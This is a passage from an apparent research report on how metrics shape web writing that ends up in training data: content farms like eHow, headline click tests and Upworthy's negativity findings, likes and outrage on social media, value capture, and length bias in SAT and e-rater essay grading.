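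The freelancer's fee was the same whether ten people or ten thousand read the article, so she had no direct reason to increase traffic. The revenue target determined the title, and her wish to finish quickly probably affected the rest. A model trained on eHow could learn to produce similar titles and short lists of steps. If it also acquired the writer's aim, that aim would be to satisfy a copy editor quickly rather than to maximise advertising revenue.

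### AOL's targets for each story

AOL, an internet company that still got much of its income from dial-up subscribers, wanted to make its websites more profitable. *The AOL Way* (Mitchell, 2011) reported that Business Insider published the company's leaked plan on 1 February 2011. CBS News' *No Matter How Much Sausage AOL Grinds, Revenue Growth Will Be Tough* compared the strategy to that of Demand Media, which paid close attention to Google's search results.

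AOL aimed to raise the median number of page views per article from 1,512 to 7,000 by the end of March, and its gross margin from 35 to 50 percent, according to HotHardware's *Leaked Business Plan Illustrate's AOL's Desperation*. It also wanted to optimize 95 percent of its stories for search engines and to include video in 70 percent, up from 4 percent. Because the page-view target was a median, at least half of all stories had to reach 7,000 views, which gave editors a reason to drop subjects that would interest only a small audience.

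Columbia Journalism Review's *Audit Notes* (2011) listed what AOL told editors to consider when choosing a story: traffic potential, revenue or profit, turnaround time and editorial integrity, in that order. Digital Media Wire listed the same four but put quality before turnaround time, so the order may not have been a strict ranking. Digital Media Wire also described a chart of how many page views each type of content needed to break even. HotHardware reported that AOL wanted 26 percent more stories, while Digital Media Wire reported that it wanted nearly twice as many.

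AOL's editors still chose the subjects, whereas Demand Media had given much of that decision to a program. But AOL's employees could see the targets and change their work to meet them. The leaked plan expected staff writers to produce five to ten stories a day, or one every 48 to 96 minutes in an eight-hour day. Its figures were goals, and the plan doesn't show that AOL reached them.

### After Panda

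Demand Media went public in January 2011 at $17 a share. Renaissance Capital noted at the time that Google had hinted days earlier that it would act against content farms. Google released its first Panda update in February. Demand Media's sites largely escaped, but another update in April sharply reduced eHow's traffic, according to Nieman Lab's *Demand Media*.

eHow had 70.5 million visitors in the United States in March 2011 and 46.3 million in September 2013, according to the Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons*. Most of that loss seems to have come in the first year, since Demand Media gave a figure of just over 48 million for January 2012, from the same measurement firm.

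Lower rankings also made new articles less attractive to commission. In the earlier example, a page with 50 expected views a month had a lifetime value of $60. If Google's changes cut the expected views to 14, the value would fall to $16.80, less than the fees. Fortune cited reports that the number of new eHow titles had dropped by more than half by November 2011, which is consistent with the formula. But the company also said it was moving away from cheap mass production, so the drop may have been partly deliberate. It later commissioned longer articles, for which Nieman Lab reported fees of up to $350.

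The change did not restore eHow's traffic. In the last quarter of 2015, content revenue fell 44 percent from a year earlier, which Demand Media attributed mainly to falling traffic at eHow and lower advertising income per view. By the time it renamed itself Leaf Group the next year, the company earned most of its revenue from online marketplaces for art and design, though it still listed eHow among its sites. Websites that use language models have since taken over much of the trade in cheap search-driven articles, which they produce for far less than $15 each.

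Panda reduced the number of people who saw eHow's articles, but it didn't delete them. More than 3 million were still online in early 2012, after most of the fall in traffic, and crawlers could collect them. In 2015 Demand Media listed "refining and consolidating" its library among the changes it was making to its sites. Any page it removed could still survive in an earlier crawl.

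## News headlines chosen by click tests

Demand Media's program estimated what a title would earn before anyone had written the article. News sites usually have the article already, and many test headlines to find the one that draws the most readers. In a headline test, or A/B test, editors write several headlines for one story and the site shows each to a random group of visitors. The editors normally keep the one with the highest click rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the site showed the headline. A crawler that arrives after the test saves only the headline they kept.

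A printed newspaper was sold as a whole, but online each article has to attract its own readers, and many people see only the headline. *All the News That's Fit to Change*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), compares two NBC News headlines for the same story about Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank: "Bernanke: More Execs Deserved Jail for Financial Crisis" and "Bernanke Thinks More Execs Should Have Been Investigated". People who read no further would come away with different beliefs about what he thought.

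Clickbait is writing designed mainly to attract clicks. No single feature defines it, according to *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025). Typical clickbait headlines are long and conversational, and they leave a curiosity gap by withholding something the reader can learn only by opening the article. One of the paper's examples is "She Didn't Believe It When She Saw It", which identifies neither the woman nor what she saw. A traditional headline such as "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt" gives the main point even to people who never click.

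### How newsrooms use the tests

Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019), in *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing*, interviewed nine people at publishers and one at a company that supplied testing software. A writer or editor usually entered between two and five headlines. Each visitor to a chosen page, usually the home page, saw one of them, and the test often ran until the difference was statistically significant. Some systems then showed everyone the winner, while others left the decision to staff.

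All the interviewees wanted more traffic. They also wanted headlines that conveyed the story and suited the publication. They mostly thought the two aims were compatible, though they described some cases where the aims conflicted. People who run headline tests are unlikely to describe their own work as clickbait, so their opinion is weak evidence that the aims rarely conflict.

The tests also changed how people wrote. One interviewee used the results to train junior writers. Several had become more selective about what they tested, partly because the lessons no longer changed much. These lessons were consistent across newsrooms and included using numbers and starting explanatory headlines with "how" or "why". A writer who has learned what wins will write that way even for stories that nobody tests, so the style can spread far beyond the tested headlines.

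Headline testing is common. Chartbeat, a company that measures readership for publishers, ran more than a million tests on 1,314 websites between April 2015 and April 2020. *Anticipating Attention* (Hagar, Diakopoulos and DeWilde, 2021) analyzed 140,918 of these that were in English and had a clear winner. Nearly three-quarters of the analyzed tests compared only two headlines. The median winner's click rate was 23 percent above the average for its test, which in a test of two headlines means about 60 percent above the loser's. The gain across all tests must be smaller, because the study left out tests without a clear winner and because some winners were partly lucky.

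They then trained a program to predict a headline's performance from its text, and it did only modestly better than simple baselines. They concluded that any particular style of writing has a marginal effect, and that readers' habits and the headline's context matter more. If style has so little effect, each test will push headlines only slightly toward any one style. A noticeable change would take many tests, or writers who copy what they believe works.

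### Negative words at Upworthy

Upworthy, a US website that started in 2012, tested every article it published. In *The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records of 32,487 tests from January 2013 to April 2015. The tests covered 150,817 versions and 538 million showings. Each version combined a headline with a picture and sometimes a short text. Editors watched the results come in, decided when to stop each test, and could publish a version other than the winner.

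The method was very successful for a while. By the end of 2013, according to Matias and colleagues, people shared Upworthy's articles on Facebook more often than those of all mainstream US media combined, and many publishers copied its headlines. In 2015 one of Upworthy's founders apologised for having "kind of" broken the internet.

Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, used the archive to test whether negative words bring more clicks. They developed their hypotheses and methods on a smaller sample, and received the main data only after the journal had conditionally accepted their plan. This kept them from choosing a method because it gave an interesting answer. Of the 22,743 tests in the main data, they kept the 12,448 that varied the headline, with 53,699 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. They counted positive and negative words with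 a standard word list, and their statistical model accounted for some stories being more popular regardless of headline.

In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These changes are relative, so one negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39 percent to about 1.42 percent. The average headline received about 52 clicks, so a negative word added roughly one click, while chance alone commonly moves a count of that size by seven. No editor could have noticed the effect in a single test, but if negative headlines win slightly more often, the headlines that stay on the site will still be slightly more negative.

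Longer headlines also got more clicks, and a typical difference in length had more than twice the effect of a typical difference in the use of negative words. As Robertson and colleagues had predicted, words associated with sadness raised the click rate and words associated with joy lowered it. They had also expected fear and anger to attract clicks, but fear words lowered the rate and anger words had no clear effect. They suggest that such emotions may matter more when people decide what to share, which others can see, than when they decide what to read.

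Upworthy randomized which headline each reader saw, but not which headlines had negative words, so a headline with more of them may differ from its rivals in other ways. In one test, 0.92 percent of viewers clicked a headline that asked them to imagine being raped at work and then silenced by their boss, while 0.21 percent clicked the alternative, which asked people who support the troops to give up 12 minutes. The winner was more negative, but it was also the only one that revealed what the story was about.

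In *Correction to: The Upworthy Research Archive*, Matias, Munger and colleagues warned in 2024 that 7,004 of the archive's tests, or 22 percent, may not have been properly randomised. They suspect that a service storing copies of Upworthy's pages gave everyone the same version until the copy expired, then gave everyone the next one, so different versions would have reached readers at different times of day. Matias (2024) reported that Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without these tests and got nearly identical results. So did Gligorić and colleagues, who had compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and also found that negative words and longer headlines attracted clicks.

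Two groups independently submitted papers on negativity in the same week, with almost the same findings, and then began working together, according to LMU's *A new take on an old adage*. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one group's choices, but both groups used Upworthy's data, and readers of other sites may respond differently.

### What picking the winner does to quality

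A more negative headline can be more or less informative. To see how a click test affects quality, suppose an editor has four headlines for a story. Each has an informativeness q, meaning how well it conveys the article's contents, and an empty appeal c, which attracts clicks without informing anyone. Both vary across headlines along a bell curve with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1 for q and s for c. Clicks rise with q + c, and the test is large enough to find the headline with the highest total.

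An editor who picks at random can expect a q of 0. One who could see q directly and picked the best of the four could expect 1.03, the average of the highest of four draws from a standard bell curve. With a click test, the winner's expected informativeness is

expected q = 1.03 · (1 + ρs) / √(1 + s² + 2ρs)

where ρ is the correlation between q and c. The square root is the standard deviation of the total, and the fraction is how much q rises, on average, when the total rises by one of its standard deviations.

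| Spread of empty appeal (s) | Correlation with informativeness (ρ) | Winner's expected q | Winner's expected c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.46 | 1.84 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.46 | 1.84 |

When appeal varies as much as informativeness and the two are unrelated, each accounts for half of the winning headline's advantage. When appeal varies twice as much, informativeness accounts for only a fifth, but the winner is still better than a headline picked at random. The test does worse than a random pick only in the last row, where appealing headlines tend to be uninformative.

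The winner's expected q is negative only if ρs is below −1, so with s = 2 the correlation has to be below −0.5. With a correlation of −0.3, the expected q would still be 0.21. If appeal varies no more than informativeness, the expected q can't be negative. Most of the Chartbeat tests compared two headlines, for which 0.56 replaces 1.03, so both the gains and the losses would be little more than half as large.

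The calculation assumes that the click test doesn't affect which four headlines the editor starts with. Writers who have learned from earlier tests may offer four headlines with a lower average q. In the second row, a fall of half a standard deviation would cancel the gain from testing, and a larger fall would leave the chosen headline with a lower q, on average, than if there had been no testing.

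### Whether appeal and informativeness conflict

A curiosity gap puts attracting clicks in direct conflict with informing readers, because the writer leaves information out to make the headline more tempting. This doesn't always work. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, analysed 8,977 headline experiments using an automated measure of how concrete each headline was. A more concrete headline got more clicks when the headlines being tested were very vague, but fewer when they were already very concrete. Click tests should therefore improve the vaguest headlines, and favour leaving something out only when the alternatives give away most of the story.

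This may explain why earlier experiments disagreed about clickbait. *The curiosity effect* reports that readers of nine local newspaper websites preferred headlines that summarised the article to ones that withheld information. *The Language That Drives Engagement*, another analysis of Upworthy's tests, concludes that wording affects clicks but that earlier research is a poor guide to whether a given feature will raise or lower them.

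Clicks can also reward clarity. In a survey experiment with 524 participants, *Reading dies in complexity* compared simple and complex versions of a *Washington Post* headline, and the odds of choosing the simple version were 2.83 times as high. Robertson and colleagues also found that complex wording slightly reduced clicks. Plain wording helps readers as long as it doesn't leave out anything important.

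### Two decades of headlines

If publishers select and copy headlines that win click tests, headlines across the news industry should change over time. Nickl and colleagues looked for such a change in about 40 million English-language headlines. About 9 million came from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia, from roughly 2000 onward. The rest came from a collection that has drawn on news sites in 20 countries since 2010. For comparison, they measured the same features in Upworthy's headlines and in the titles of 2.3 million scientific papers.

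News headlines became about five words longer over two decades. They also became more likely to contain a verb, a pronoun or a question word such as "why". About half of the *New York Times*'s headlines in 2000 were noun phrases, like "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", but this form became less common. Headlines also became more negative, while the titles of scientific papers became less so. On many of these measures, news headlines started out closer to the scientific titles and moved toward Upworthy's.

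The trends were similar at more and less reliable outlets, although the researchers left out the least reliable ones. They were also similar across sections of the *New York Times*, so a shift in coverage between sections can't explain them. Negative headlines increased most at right-leaning outlets.

The headlines changed in the direction that won clicks in the Upworthy tests, but Nickl and colleagues had no data on which headlines had been tested or how many clicks they got. Their statistical models used only the year of publication, and many other things changed over those years. Headlines could have grown longer because web pages have more room for them than printed pages. Written English may have become more informal everywhere. Journalists could also have copied each other without any effect on clicks. Nickl and colleagues cite an experiment by Kuiken and colleagues in which journalists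 who rewrote headlines for online readers made them longer, although this didn't raise the click rate. Headlines could also have become more negative partly because the news did, since the period included a worldwide financial crisis.

Nickl and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that headlines were adapting to the internet, but write that they can only speculate about how. In a statement from the Max Planck Society, *Journalism*, Nickl went further, saying that these features prevail because they are more successful in the competition for attention online. The data are consistent with this, but they can't separate the effect of click metrics from the effect of cheap space online. Comparing the same outlets before and after they began testing headlines would provide much better evidence.

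### Reading time and subscriptions

Publishers can learn from clicks which stories people want to open, which editors used to guess. But people may click on things they would not choose on reflection. *Urges now, interests later* separates the urge to know something immediately from lasting interest, and reports that people favour the urge when choosing for the present. Click tests measure choices for the present, made in a second or two.

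Clickbait may also become less effective as readers get used to it. Robertson and colleagues found much lower click rates on headlines from later in the archive, and suggest that Upworthy's style worked best while it was new. Upworthy's readership may also have changed, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

Some companies have moved to other metrics. Facebook's feed once favoured articles that got many clicks, which helped Upworthy do very well. Facebook then gave more weight to other signals, including likes, shares and viewing time, and in 2016 announced it would show headlines in Upworthy's style less prominently. Upworthy's articles became less visible and its business suffered. News headlines as a whole did not return to the older form, since Nickl and colleagues found them getting longer and more negative in the collection that starts in 2010.

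The *Guardian* now shows a "Deeply read" list beside "Most viewed" on its home page. A misleading headline should do worse on a measure of reading than on a count of clicks, because disappointed readers leave. However, the list helps readers choose between articles and isn't used to choose between headlines for the same article.

Publishers that depend on subscriptions have more reason to avoid disappointing readers, who can cancel. They still want clicks because, as Hagar and colleagues point out, opening an article is often the first step toward subscribing. The *New York Times*, which has charged online readers since 2011, also tests headlines, and its headlines changed over the two decades in much the same way as the other outlets' did. Nickl and colleagues did not group outlets by how they earn money, so it remains unclear whether subscriptions slowed the change.

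## Social media posts shaped by likes and shares

Affiliate sites, content farms and news sites write to their metrics to make money. Most people who post on social media earn nothing from it, but they see how many likes and shares each post gets, often within minutes. If these counts affect what people write next, they train the writer much as rewards train a model in reinforcement learning.

### Outrage that earns likes

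Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, tested this on Twitter (renamed X in 2023). They counted a tweet as moral outrage if its author responded to a perceived wrong with feelings such as anger or disgust, and blamed someone or wanted them punished. They trained a program on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise outrage, and it was right about 75 percent of the time.

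They then collected 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's 2018 confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger whom United Airlines had forcibly removed from an overbooked plane. The researchers tested whether users sent more outraged tweets the day after their outraged tweets received more likes and shares. They adjusted for each user's number of followers, total tweets, recent outrage and feedback on other tweets. When feedback for outrage doubled, for example from 5 likes and shares to 10, users expressed 2 to 3 percent more outrage the next day.

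A scandal that grows over two days could also explain this pattern, since it might bring more likes on the first day and more anger on the second. The result held when Brady and colleagues allowed for events that affected everyone on a given day, but that adjustment wouldn't account for a story that only some users were following.

They therefore ran two experiments with 120 participants each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a made-up network and then chose 30 times between an outraged tweet and a neutral one to repost. They could earn a bonus for collecting likes. In the first experiment, outraged tweets got more likes. Among participants whose network had looked neutral, the odds of choosing outrage rose by about 10 percent with each choice. In the second experiment, neutral tweets got more likes in the neutral network, and participants learned to choose them.

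Participants also learned by watching. Those who had scrolled through a mostly outraged feed picked outrage on their first choice by odds of about 5 to 1, before they had received any likes. The outraged tweets in that feed displayed about 250 likes each, and the neutral ones about 25, so participants could see both what was common and what was popular. Their behavior was similar to that of the students who copied winning documents in the ranking contest.

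The bonus gave participants the aim of collecting likes, so these experiments show that people can learn from likes what to post, but not whether they would care about likes without being paid. Participants also chose between tweets that other people had written, which is easier than changing how they write.

### Likes and the timing of posts

Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, asked whether likes affect how soon people post again. They adapted a model of how animals decide how fast to press a lever for food. The net reward from a post is

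δ = R − C/τ − R̄ · τ

where R is the number of likes, τ is the time since the last post, C is the effort of posting, and R̄ is the user's running estimate of the average net reward. The term C/τ makes posting in quick succession costly. The term R̄ · τ is the cost of waiting, since a user who waits misses likes that she could have earned. If a longer wait than last time brings a negative δ, the model shortens the next wait, and if it brings a positive δ, the model lengthens it.

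For a given number of likes, the sum of the two costs is smallest when the gap between posts is τ = √(C/R̄), where R̄ is the average reward per day. If C is 36 and R̄ is 4, the best gap is three days. If R̄ rises to 9, the best gap falls to two days. The model therefore predicts that people will post more often when they are getting more likes than usual.

The researchers tested this on 851,946 Instagram posts by 2,039 people and 190,721 posts on three forums about fashion and gardening. For about 70 percent of the Instagram users, the model described the timing of posts better than a model without learning. The gaps between a user's posts were about 18 percent (8 hours) shorter when the user's estimated reward was high than when it was low. On the forums, they were 8 to 18 percent shorter. In an experiment, 176 people posted memes for 25 minutes while the researchers controlled the likes.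 Gaps were about 11 percent longer when each post got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19.

Lindström and colleagues studied the timing of posts, not their content, but timing also affects what a crawler finds. If people whose posts are popular post more often and others post less, the popular writers' work makes up a larger share of the site, even if no one changes style.

Likes don't fully explain when people post. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, studied 2,696 Twitter users and found that the best model combined reward learning with habit, the tendency to keep posting at a recent pace whatever the feedback. The most frequent posters showed more signs of habit.

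### What the feed shows and what users want

A post can get likes only from people who see it, and who sees it depends largely on the site's ranking. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would share a tweet, reply to it or linger on it for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared this ranking with a chronological feed.

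The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed, and the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, and a positive number means the ranked feed scored higher.

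| Users' ratings | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility toward the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents afterwards | −0.17 |
| Wish to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The ranked feed showed people political tweets that they wanted less than the ones in a chronological feed, yet Twitter's own experiments had found that it increased the time people spent on the site. This is clearer evidence of a conflict between a metric and readers' wishes than the headline tests, because Milli and colleagues asked the same readers about the same tweets. But across all subjects, people wanted the ranked feed's tweets slightly more than the chronological feed's, so engagement was still a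 guide to their wishes, though a weak one.

The researchers also re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by how much the user wanted to see them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, mostly because users had rejected tweets by their opponents and tweets hostile to their own side. Hostility toward opponents stayed about the same. If political discussion should expose people to views they dislike, giving readers what they say they want may not serve that purpose well either.

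The audit's sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The audit measured how the ranking selects among tweets that people had already written, but it didn't measure how the ranking affects what they write. If the ranking shows angry tweets to more people, those tweets will probably get more likes, and the outrage experiments suggest that their authors will then write more of them. Anger would then increase in the chronological feed too, so comparing the two feeds would understate the ranking's total effect. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility but had only one snapshot of each user's feed.

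### Value capture

A person can learn what gets likes without coming to want likes above all else. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes how people come to want such things. A person starts with values that are rich, subtle or still developing. She then encounters a simplified version of them in her surroundings, often a number. Finally, that version comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to her own circumstances. In one of his examples, someone joins Twitter to connect with people and have fun, but comes to care more about likes, shares and followers.

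Nguyen's *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* (2021) compares like counts to the score in a game. Conversation has many purposes, such as understanding someone or cheering them up, and it is often hard to know whether it succeeded. Likes are tempting because they give a clear answer. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes Nguyen as saying that eventually "the simplified version takes over", from an interview about his new book, *The Score*. A reply in the journal *Inquiry*, *Why Twitter does not gamify communication*, disputes the comparison with games.

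Nguyen objects to value capture, though he doesn't think it is always wrong. He argues that people do better with aims they can adjust as they find out what suits them, and Twitter users can't adjust what a like measures. He is a rock climber, and he was miserable while he tried to move up the sport's difficulty scale. He became happier when he started looking for elegant climbs instead.

He also excludes people who use a metric as a rough guide and occasionally check that it still serves their real aim. This makes some cases hard to classify. A virologist who posts to inform the public may be pleased when a post gets many likes, but that isn't value capture. She can also treat likes as a sign that an explanation was clear without it being value capture, as long as she reads the replies to see what people understood.

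Suppose someone posts about research findings to inform people. One day she leaves out a caveat, gets three times as many likes as usual, and sees from the replies that many readers have misunderstood the finding. If she counts the post as a success and leaves out the next caveat too, likes may have replaced informing people as her measure of success. She might still sincerely say that she posts to inform people. Nguyen calls this application capture, in which a person describes her values as before but uses the metric to judge whether she is living up to them. His example is an academic who says he cares about truth but judges his articles by their citations.

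But the virologist might have a good reason to leave out the caveat. Popular posts reach more people, and she may think a slightly misleading message to 10,000 readers does more good than a precise one to 500. She would then be adapting to the metric to serve her original aim of informing people.

### How to tell capture from adaptation

An experimenter could test these explanations by removing the practical value of likes. The site would still display likes, but it would show every post to the same 10,000 people, tell the virologist so, and give her quiz results on how well readers understood each post. If she had wanted likes only for their reach, she should now put the caveats back. If she still left them out, that would suggest capture, although she might just be writing out of habit.

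The experimenter could test for habit by arranging for posts with caveats to receive more likes. A writer seeking likes should soon start adding caveats, while a habitual writer would change more slowly. Hiding the likes would be a weaker test, because both kinds of writer might carry on as before for some time.

Neither the outrage studies nor the timing studies included such a test, and their results are consistent with all three explanations. Nguyen relies on other researchers for evidence that capture happens. He cites Espeland and Sauder's research on the *US News* rankings of American law schools. Many schools gave up distinctive missions after the rankings appeared, but a school that fell lost donations and applicants, so he accepts that its administrators may have been responding to incentives without changing their values. He considers prospective students a clearer case because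 most seemed to care about the rankings directly. His other example is the United Nations' ranking of countries by human development, which governments tried hard to climb even though it carried no concrete rewards. Prestige could still have been useful to them, so even this case doesn't completely rule out adaptation.

A crawler that collected the virologist's posts from an ordinary year would save much the same text whether she was captured, adapting or following a habit. Identifying her motives would require posts from before and after a change in the rewards.

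### Small effects and quiet accounts

A 2 to 3 percent increase when feedback doubles is small. Brady and colleagues argue that such effects can add up over time and across a large network, but one user's outrage can't grow very far this way. If each doubling of feedback added 3 percent, a user would need about 23 doublings to become twice as outraged, which would take her from 5 likes to more than 40 million. The effect was also smaller for people who had been tweeting for longer. They may have done most of their learning before the study began, so the figure may understate how much likes had already changed them. Data from new users' first weeks could test this.

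Likes probably also have little influence on what most people write, because they get so few. Everyone in the study by Turner and colleagues had posted at least 80 times, but the median user averaged about one like per post. A few very popular accounts raised the mean to 17 in one half of the sample and 37 in the other. A training set that favours popular posts, such as one filtered by scores on the forum site Reddit, may include more writing by people who get enough feedback to learn from it.

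The evidence that readers reward outrage is also mixed. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* describes an earlier finding that each word with both moral and emotional content raised a tweet's expected shares by about 20 percent. Milli and colleagues report that later attempts to replicate this had mixed results. If the extra shares are unreliable, people have less reason to learn to express outrage, though they could still learn to post whatever their own followers like. The link between feedback and later outrage has held up better so far, since it appeared in both groups of Twitter users. Disapproval may work differently from likes. Lindström and colleagues cite a study by Cheng and colleagues in which people whose posts received negative ratings went on to write worse posts, whereas simple reward learning would predict better ones.

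Finally, many people know they are performing for an audience. This doesn't protect them from value capture, which on Nguyen's account can be entirely voluntary, as when someone buys a step counter because she wants the number to motivate her. But it makes a furious tweet poor evidence of how its writer feels. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked people on Twitter how outraged they were and asked others to judge this from their messages. The readers consistently inferred more outrage than the writers reported. A language model learns from the same messages without the writers' reports, so it could also learn to overestimate people's anger.

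## Essays written for grades and papers written for publication

Developers who clean a web crawl usually want to keep essays and scientific papers, and some use classifiers that favour educational text. This writing looks very different from a product list or an angry tweet, but its authors also write for scores. Students want grades, and researchers need publications and citations to get jobs and funding.

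### Length and the SAT essay

In March 2005 the College Board added a 25-minute essay to the SAT, an American university admissions test. Two graders each scored it from 1 to 6. Les Perelman, who helped direct undergraduate writing at MIT, studied the 54 graded samples that the College Board had made public. The shortest, at about 100 words, scored 1, and the longest, at about 400, scored 6, according to *SAT Essay Test Rewards Length and Ignores Errors* (Winerip, 2005). Perelman estimated that anyone who graded the samples by length alone would be right more than 90 percent of the time.

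Essays could also score well despite factual errors. One sample with a perfect 6 put the attack on Fort Sumter, which began the American Civil War, in late 1862 instead of early 1861. The official guide told graders to overlook errors that didn't affect the quality of the writing, such as calling *Anna Karenina* a play by the French author Joseph Conrad. Graders spent two to three minutes on each essay, so they had almost no time to check facts. Perelman said he would advise students to write as much as possible and include lots of facts, "even if they're made up".

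Sample essays used to train graders are probably clearer cases than ordinary essays. *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, a College Board study by Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, examined 2,820 essays from the first three tests. The correlation between word count and score was 0.62, so length accounted for 39 percent of the variation in scores. An extra 100 words went with about 1.3 more points on the combined scale of 2 to 12. The average essay had 290 words, but one with only 220 scored 11. Five-paragraph essays had the highest average score, though the number of paragraphs made little difference among essays of the same length.

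The official criteria included clear reasoning, appropriate evidence and precise language, and did not mention length. Kobrin and colleagues argued that a writer needs a certain length to develop a point of view, and students who write well may also write quickly. Researchers would need essays that differ only in length to find out whether graders reward length itself, and Kobrin and colleagues proposed such an experiment. UPI (2010) reported that Milo Beckman, a New York student, took the test twice and got a higher score for his second essay, which was longer and, he thought, worse. He then collected 115 results from other students and found that longer essays almost always scored higher.

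Essay length seems to predict scores much more strongly when students have little time to write. Perelman compared several sets of essays in *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*. Length accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the variation in scores when students had 25 minutes, about 20 percent when they had an hour, and at most 10 percent when they had 72 hours. The sets came from different tests and students, so time may not explain the whole difference. Still, length probably distorts grades much less in ordinary coursework with a set length than in exam essays.

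### Nonsense that a program graded highly

The Educational Testing Service (ETS) grades essays for the GRE, a test for graduate school, using people and a program called e-rater. Perelman (2020), in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, explains that the program adds up weighted measurements of an essay. ETS sets the weights to match the totals as closely as possible to the scores human graders gave a large collection of essays. For organisation and development, the program counts paragraphs and measures their average length. For vocabulary, it measures how long and how rare the words are. Skilled writers' essays usually have these features, but a student can add them without writing well, which Perelman compares to buying books by the foot to look well read.

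In 2014 Perelman and three students built BABEL, a program that turns one to three keywords into an essay with no meaning. One of its essays included the claim that "theatre constitutes both a generous atelier and a scrofulous contradiction". Perelman submitted 38 such essays to ETS's practice site. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit. He had reached that length by shuffling together the paragraphs of two essays generated from the same keywords.

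Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) responded for ETS in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays and confirmed that e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. A newer version gave somewhat lower scores, but they were still much too high. They also trained a detector that separated BABEL essays from real ones perfectly in a test. Among 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100, and human graders had considered nearly all of those unscorable or given them the lowest score. They noted that a person rescores an essay when e-rater and the first human grader disagree widely, so a student couldn't expect a top GRE score for gibberish.

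Perelman objected that no student could run BABEL in an exam room, and that the detector wouldn't catch a student who pads an essay and memorises rare words. The evidence that these tactics work is mixed. Cahill and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5 percent of an essay's words with longer, rarer ones, and 80 to 90 percent of scores didn't change. Perelman cites ETS research in which e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a point higher than human graders did. The ETS researchers thought this might be because coaching schools have students memorise long passages. E-rater rewards a well-written passage even if it is slightly off topic, but a human grader may notice that it is.

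### From the exam room to the web

Most exam essays never reach the web, but many texts that teach people to write them do. The College Board put 23 graded samples on its website as a guide for students. PrepScholar, a test preparation firm, published a page explaining how essay length affects SAT scores and has kept it online since the College Board dropped the essay. Other sites sell essays to students. *Generative Models are Unsupervised Predictors of Page Quality* (Bahri, Metzler and colleagues, 2020) reports finding such sites among web pages with low scores for language quality.

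Students who don't know what graders want can copy essays that did well, as authors in the ranking contest copied winning documents. Graders at Brooklyn College once found a batch of placement essays that all used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph. Websites that offer model essays have a reason to choose ones with high marks, so high-scoring essays are probably overrepresented in web crawls.

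### Ten hours and two kinds of effort

Padding an essay takes time that the student could spend checking it. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom worked out when this kind of trade-off becomes a problem. One of their examples is a teacher who may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking because their pay depends on test scores.

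In a simple version of their model, a student puts effort t₁ into features that a grader can measure, such as length, and effort t₂ into something the grader can't measure, such as whether the argument is right. She receives w for each unit of measured effort. She also values each unit of unmeasured effort at some fixed amount, perhaps because she is curious. The two efforts together cost her C(t₁, t₂) in time and fatigue, and she adds to each until another unit would cost more than it brings. If w goes up, her unmeasured effort changes at the rate

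dt₂/dw = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of effort gets harder as she does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder one kind gets as she does more of the other. The denominator is positive if effort gets harder fast enough to give her a single best choice. A stronger reward for the measured part therefore reduces unmeasured effort if C₁₂ is positive, meaning that the two kinds compete, and increases both kinds if C₁₂ is negative.

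When a student's time is limited, work on the features a grader measures takes time away from checking her argument. Suppose she has ten hours and spends x of them on measured features and y on checking her argument, with diminishing returns to each. The essay's quality is √x + √y, but she maximises g√x + √y, where g is larger when the grade matters more to her. She therefore divides her time so that x/y = g².

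| Weight on measured features (g) | Hours on measured features | Hours on checking | Measured score (√x) | Quality (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

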